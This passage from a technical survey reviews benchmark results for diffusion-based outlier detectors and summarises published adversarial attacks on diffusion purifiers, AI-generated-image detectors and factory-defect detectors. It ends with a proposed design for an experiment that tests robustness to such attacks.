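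DUO's large lead on bigger images is harder to explain by such details. With FFHQ faces as the normal data, its AUROC averaged 99.9% against animal faces and microscope images, compared with 82.6% for the best earlier method. With small ImageNet photographs as the normal data, DUO scored 95.2% on house numbers and 81.3% on textures, while the noise method scored 20.8% on house numbers.

DUO's two hardest dataset pairs both have CIFAR-100 as the normal data. With CIFAR-10 as the outliers, it scored 65.7%, the best result in the comparison, but it still ranked about one in three pairs of normal and outlier images the wrong way round. With the two datasets swapped, it reached 87.6%.

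DUO scored 54.4% on CelebA faces, well behind DiffPath and SCOPED, although their face model gave them an obvious advantage. Restoration error alone would have scored 69.7% and sensitivity alone 50.1%, but the rule based on rotated and flipped photographs had put about two thirds of the weight on sensitivity. Javid and colleagues also tested a variant of DUO that used some real outliers to help choose its layer and noise levels, which raised the result to 76.9%. Those outliers were also CelebA faces, so the improvement is weak evidence of how the variant would handle an unfamiliar source.

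## Do diffusion-based scores survive a deliberate attack?

The tests of diffusion scores described so far used natural outliers. A deliberate attacker would change an outlier until the model restored it well, assigned it a high likelihood or denoised it along an ordinary path. Diffusion scores seem well protected against this, because they add noise to the image before scoring it and because their gradients take a lot of computation. Most of the evidence on this comes from related work that uses diffusion models to clean images for a classifier or to recognise AI-generated pictures.

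### Does the noise drown the attack?

Cao, Lin and Chen (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model*, built a detector for factory defects that adds noise up to diffusion step 100 of 1,000. With their noise schedule and the usual scaling of pixel values, this noise has a standard deviation of about 43 on the 0–255 pixel scale. Their attacker may change each pixel value by at most 2, which seems too small to succeed against that much noise.

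But the noise spreads over every direction in pixel space, while the attacker's change lies along just one. The images have 196,608 values, so changing each by 2 levels moves an image a distance of $2\sqrt{196{,}608}\approx887$. The noise has a standard deviation of only 43 along that direction, so the change is about 20 standard deviations long, and the noisy image still contains clear evidence of it. A random change may have little effect on the network, but an attacker with gradients can look for one that has a large effect.

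Studies of purification, which adds noise to an image and then removes it, also suggest that the diffusion model doesn't simply remove attacks. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested an attacker who knows the random draws in advance, and concluded that purifiers rely on randomness to evade attacks and cannot remove them. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that purification rarely restores an altered image to the original and more often just smooths out the effects of the change.

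### Getting a gradient through the denoising steps

In *DiffAttack*, Kang, Song and Li (2023) list the obstacles to a gradient attack. The many denoising steps form a very deep network, so gradients can vanish or explode, and computing them takes a lot of memory. The added noise also makes the result different each time.

Attackers deal with the randomness by averaging the gradient over $N$ draws of the noise:

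$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_\epsilon[s(x,\epsilon)]\approx\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N\nabla_x s(x,\epsilon_n)$$

The random error shrinks with $\sqrt N$, so 20 draws reduce it by a factor of about 4.5. For the depth and memory, they have four main options:

- **Substitution.** Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) uses the gradient of a simpler function, as in the attack on PixelDefend. For purifiers, this is usually the identity, which returns its input unchanged.
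- **The adjoint method.** The attacker solves a second equation backwards along the denoising path to obtain the gradient. This takes little memory, but its accuracy depends on the numerical solver.
- **Fewer steps.** A surrogate removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, and the attacker differentiates through those. For some detectors, a single step is enough.
- **Checkpointing.** The attacker saves the image after every step, then works backwards, recomputing one step at a time. This gives the exact gradient and roughly doubles the computing time.

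BPDA is a poor choice for restoration scores in particular. If $D(x)$ is the restored image and $J$ is the matrix of its derivatives with respect to $x$, the squared restoration error has the gradient

$$\nabla_x\|x-D(x)\|^2=2\,(I-J)^\top(x-D(x))$$

Replacing $D$ with the identity sets $J=I$, which makes the gradient zero everywhere. An attacker could instead treat the restored image as fixed, which sets $J=0$, but each step would then move the outlier towards its own restoration and repair the feature that made it an outlier. To keep that feature, the attacker needs the real $J$ to work out how to change the image so that the model reproduces the feature.

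BPDA is still used because it takes little computation. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) tested its defence with BPDA and averaging because differentiating through the whole process took too much computation. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* explains that this can mislead because diffusion purifiers noticeably change even clean images. The identity function therefore approximates them poorly, although it works fairly well for blurring or JPEG compression.

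### How purification lost its robustness

Attacks on DiffPure, the purifier mentioned earlier, show how much the choice of gradient matters. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, attacked it with exact gradients, computed using checkpointing. They used 510 CIFAR-10 images, 100 attack steps and 20 random draws per step. The table compares their results with earlier ones, all for changes of up to 8 levels. The tests differ in other details, so small gaps between results mean little.

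| Gradient | Source of the figure | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | Du and colleagues | 86.08% |
| BPDA | *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* | 81.45% |
| Adjoint | *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* | 74.38% |
| Adjoint | DiffPure's developers | 70.64% |
| Fewer steps | *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* | 46.84% |
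| Exact | *ADBM* | 45.83% |
| Exact | Du and colleagues | 42.75% |

The same defence's measured accuracy halved between the weakest attack and the strongest. Other defences lost even more. GDMP, another diffusion purifier, fell from 75.59% accuracy under BPDA to 24.06% when *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* attacked it through a shortened denoising process. An energy-based purifier, which also cleans images in many random steps, fell from 54.90% under BPDA to 6.08% under an attack that used exact gradients.

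Checkpointing gives exact gradients in principle, but Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found faults in all the earlier checkpointing code they examined. In some cases, rounding could make the backward pass use slightly different time steps from the forward pass. They also argue that an attack with correct gradients manipulates the purifier rather than merely bypassing it. Because the diffusion model is a neural network, an altered image can steer its output at every denoising step until it produces an image that the classifier gets wrong.

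Researchers also disagree about whether an attack should average over all random draws. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *DiffHammer* that this weakens the attack, and they target only the vulnerable draws. Kassis and colleagues report that this and other special techniques produced weaker attacks than plain gradients computed correctly.

### How many tries does the attacker get?

With a random defence, the result also depends on what counts as a success. Suppose an altered image fools the defence on 20% of draws. The attack will usually fail in a test with one draw, and it will almost never beat a majority vote over 50 draws. But an attacker who can submit the image ten times, with one draw each time, has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once, since $1-0.8^{10}\approx0.89$.

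This can raise or lower published figures. DiffPure's accuracy was 46.88% in the original *DiffAttack* evaluation, but 61.57% when Du and colleagues reran that attack and averaged the classifier's output over 50 purifications of each altered image. Kassis and colleagues also measured the risk from repeated submissions and found that accuracy fell below 17.19%. The averaged measure suits a system that averages many purifications, while the repeated-submission measure suits a spam filter that lets people try again.

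Voting made purification more robust to changes with a per-pixel limit, but Kassis and colleagues reduced its accuracy to about 0% with smooth changes that affect many neighbouring pixels together. *TARO* (2026) repeated this attack on CIFAR-10 and also got 0.0% for both a version of DiffPure and a one-step denoising purifier, although the defence it proposes held up better. The attack limits how different the image looks instead of how much each pixel changes, so the result isn't directly comparable with those in the table.

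Smooth changes should also be useful against novelty scores, because independent noise averages out over an area. If the noise has a standard deviation of 43 levels at each pixel, its average over an 8-by-8 block has a standard deviation of only about 5 levels. Brightening the whole block by 10 levels would therefore stand out from the noise, while changing a single pixel by 10 levels would not.

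### Attacking detectors of generated images

Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Fragile Reconstruction*, attacked reconstruction scores directly. Like the ones that Demchenko and colleagues attacked, the detectors they studied use reconstruction error to separate AI-generated images from real ones. They are not novelty detectors, but they use a similar kind of score. The study covered three of them:

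- DIRE uses a diffusion model to turn the image into noise along a fixed path and back again. A trained classifier then examines the pixel-by-pixel error.
- LaRE² adds noise to a compressed version of the image and measures the error in predicting that noise. Its classifier sees both this error and the image.
- AEROBLADE doesn't use the diffusion process. It passes the image through the autoencoder that some image generators contain and applies a threshold to the LPIPS distance between input and output.

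Jiang and colleagues trained or calibrated each detector separately for each of four image generators: ADM, Stable Diffusion 1.5, FLUX and VQDM. They tested each of the 12 detectors on 5,000 real photographs from ImageNet and 5,000 generated images. The detectors worked reliably on unaltered images from the matching generator, and DIRE's accuracy was nearly perfect.

The attack was a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It ran for 100 steps, used the adjoint method to differentiate through the denoising path, and changed each pixel value by up to 8 levels. Accuracy fell to nearly 0% for all 12 detectors, so they misclassified almost every image, real or generated. With a limit of 1 level, AEROBLADE kept about 20% accuracy, but DIRE still collapsed. Random noise of up to 8 levels reduced accuracy much less, leaving DIRE at about 85% and LaRE² at about 75% on the FLUX images.

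The adjoint method had made DiffPure look more robust than it was, yet here it was good enough to defeat every detector.

### Transfer and defences

The altered images also worked against detectors the attacker had not seen. When both the detection method and the generator used for training were different, accuracy averaged between 49% and 52%. These detectors failed in a different way, tending to give every image the same answer, which scores 50% on a balanced test.

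Jiang and colleagues argue that a disrupted detector falls back on a default answer, and they fed the detectors pure noise to find out what that answer was. AEROBLADE classified all the noise as real, but the DIRE detector trained on ADM images classified all of it as generated. A transferred attack could therefore help someone pass off a generated image as real to AEROBLADE, but make the DIRE detector flag it as generated.

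Purification didn't help. In most settings, accuracy on attacked images stayed near 50%, even though the attack had not been designed to survive it. Purification also erased the faint traces that the detectors rely on, reducing accuracy on unaltered images to 62.8% for DIRE, 51.1% for LaRE² and 53.8% for AEROBLADE.

Adversarial training failed for DIRE, whose accuracy under attack was at most 3.4%. LaRE² reached 23% to 39% with three generators and 90.3% with FLUX. But the attacks used to train LaRE² did not use gradients through the diffusion error, and its classifier also takes the image itself as input. The high accuracy with FLUX may therefore come more from the image than from the reconstruction score.

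Jiang and colleagues blame the weak signal. For DIRE, the attack's effect on the error map averaged about 0.9 times the size of the original map. The ratios were lower for LaRE².

### What this implies for novelty detection

The result carries over to novelty detection only by inference, and that inference calls for caution. An outlier can have a much larger restoration error than a normal image, for example when the model replaces a damaged part with an intact one. Real and generated images differ far less, so an attacker has less to change.

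The attacks may also need to move the error in opposite directions, since an outlier is accepted when its reconstruction error falls, while a generated image passes as real when its error rises. The attack in *Fragile Reconstruction* made generated images pass as real and real images pass as generated. To make AEROBLADE classify a real photograph as generated, it had to lower the reconstruction error. This is the closest match to hiding an outlier, but AEROBLADE is the only one of the three detectors that doesn't use diffusion. DIRE and LaRE² pass their error maps to a trained classifier, so an attack can fool them without lowering the total error.

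### Detecting factory defects under attack

Cao and colleagues address the question more directly, because their detector, AdvRAD, learns only from normal products and has to find defects. They first placed DiffPure in front of an existing anomaly detector. DiffPure failed to remove the attack when it added little noise, and removed the defects along with the attack when it added more. On MVTec AD, a dataset of 15 kinds of product and material, the best average AUROC under attack was 53.2%, at a noise level that reduced the AUROC without an attack to 78.7%.

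AdvRAD uses this side effect. It adds noise, removes it in a single step and compares the result with the original. If the model has repaired a scratch, the difference between the two images shows where the scratch was, even if the same step also removed the attacker's changes. AdvRAD measures the error at four image scales, subtracts the average error map of normal products and takes the largest remaining deviation as the score.

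Cao and colleagues used PGD to lower the scores of defective products and raise those of normal ones, with changes of up to 2 levels:

| Data | No attack | PGD | PGD averaged over 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec AD | 93.9% | 81.1% | not reported |
| ViSA (12 kinds of object) | 96.3% | 81.3% | 73.9% |
| BTAD (3 industrial products) | 93.2% | 87.8% | not reported |

These results are strong compared with those of other detectors. CFlow and FastFlow, which fit normalizing flows to the features of a pretrained classifier, had AUROCs of 96.0% and 98.5% on clean MVTec images. Under the same attack, these fell to 0% and 2.3%. Despite its strong averages, AdvRAD failed on some categories, with an AUROC under attack of only 38.9% for cables and 39.0% for pills.

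Cao and colleagues don't say outright that PGD followed the gradient through the whole score. It very probably did, because one denoising step is easy to differentiate through and they report BPDA as a separate attack. BPDA was weaker here too, leaving an AUROC of 88.3% on MVTec.

The figures in the table probably still overstate AdvRAD's robustness. On four of the MVTec categories, PGD reduced the average AUROC only from 99.5% to 96.9%, but AutoAttack reduced it to 80.1%, and its version for random defences reduced it to 75.6%. On purifiers, AutoAttack had been weaker than PGD with averaging, so neither attack is reliable by itself. The tests also combine attacks that hide defects with attacks that cause false alarms, which are often easier, so they don't measure how often an attacker could get a defective product accepted.

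The type of noise seems to matter a great deal. Cao and colleagues also attacked AnoDDPM, a similar restoration detector that uses smooth simplex noise instead of independent Gaussian noise. A change of 2 levels cut its AUROC with one-step restoration from 83.2% to 35.3%, which shows that a change this small can defeat a diffusion restoration score. Smooth noise may leave fine pixel changes exposed, though they didn't test this explanation.

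They also used randomized smoothing to obtain guarantees for changes of total length 0.2. The guaranteed AUROC reached 98.2% for metal grids but only 12.4% for bottles. A change of that length, spread evenly over the image, alters each pixel value by about a tenth of an intensity level, and the PGD attack could make changes 17 times as long. The theorem is also flawed because it guarantees the average score, while the argument supports a guarantee only for the median. The average can fall below the threshold even when 60% of noisy copies score above it.

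### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have published a direct attack that hides outliers from the restoration, likelihood and path scores described in the previous section, though some related work comes close. *DiffDefense* (2023) reports that diffusion reconstruction error separated attacked images from clean ones with an AUROC of at least 99% for five attacks, including PGD and AutoAttack, but all five are standard attacks on classifiers. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) provides guarantees for outlier detection, but it uses diffusion to denoise the input rather than to score its novelty. The attack by Zimmermann and colleagues on the score-based classifier shows that an attacker can manipulate diffusion likelihoods, but it aimed to change the label, not to make an outlier look normal.

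The computation required no longer explains the gap. SCOPED needs about four network evaluations per score, so an attack with 100 steps and 20 draws per step would take about 8,000 evaluations, plus the gradient computation. The mask-based method uses 10,000 just to score one clean image. Ordinary backpropagation can also handle DUO's sensitivity score.

A convincing experiment would have these features:

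1. It would set the threshold on normal images, for instance at 5% false alarms, and alter only outliers that the detector rejects. Faces would be a better choice than house numbers for a CIFAR-10 detector, because restoration error already accepts many house numbers.
2. It would attack the complete score with exact gradients, including any LPIPS distance and calibration. For a detector that rejects values on both sides, such as SCOPED, the attack would aim for the middle of the normal range.
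3. It would increase the number of steps and random draws until success stopped rising, and compare the result with random changes of the same size.
4. It would report the share of outliers accepted at several limits, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8 levels, with a separate test of smooth changes that have no per-pixel limit.
5. It would score the finished images with fresh random draws, and give success rates for one submission and for ten.
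6. It would ask people whether the altered images still show the original object, since an attack could lower the restoration error simply by turning the outlier into a normal image.

Testing DUO would need extra care, because an attacker has to lower both the restoration error and the sensitivity. Against deep Bayes, copying the features of a clean image worked better than combining two goals, so the experiment should also try to make the network respond to the altered outlier as it does to a particular normal image.
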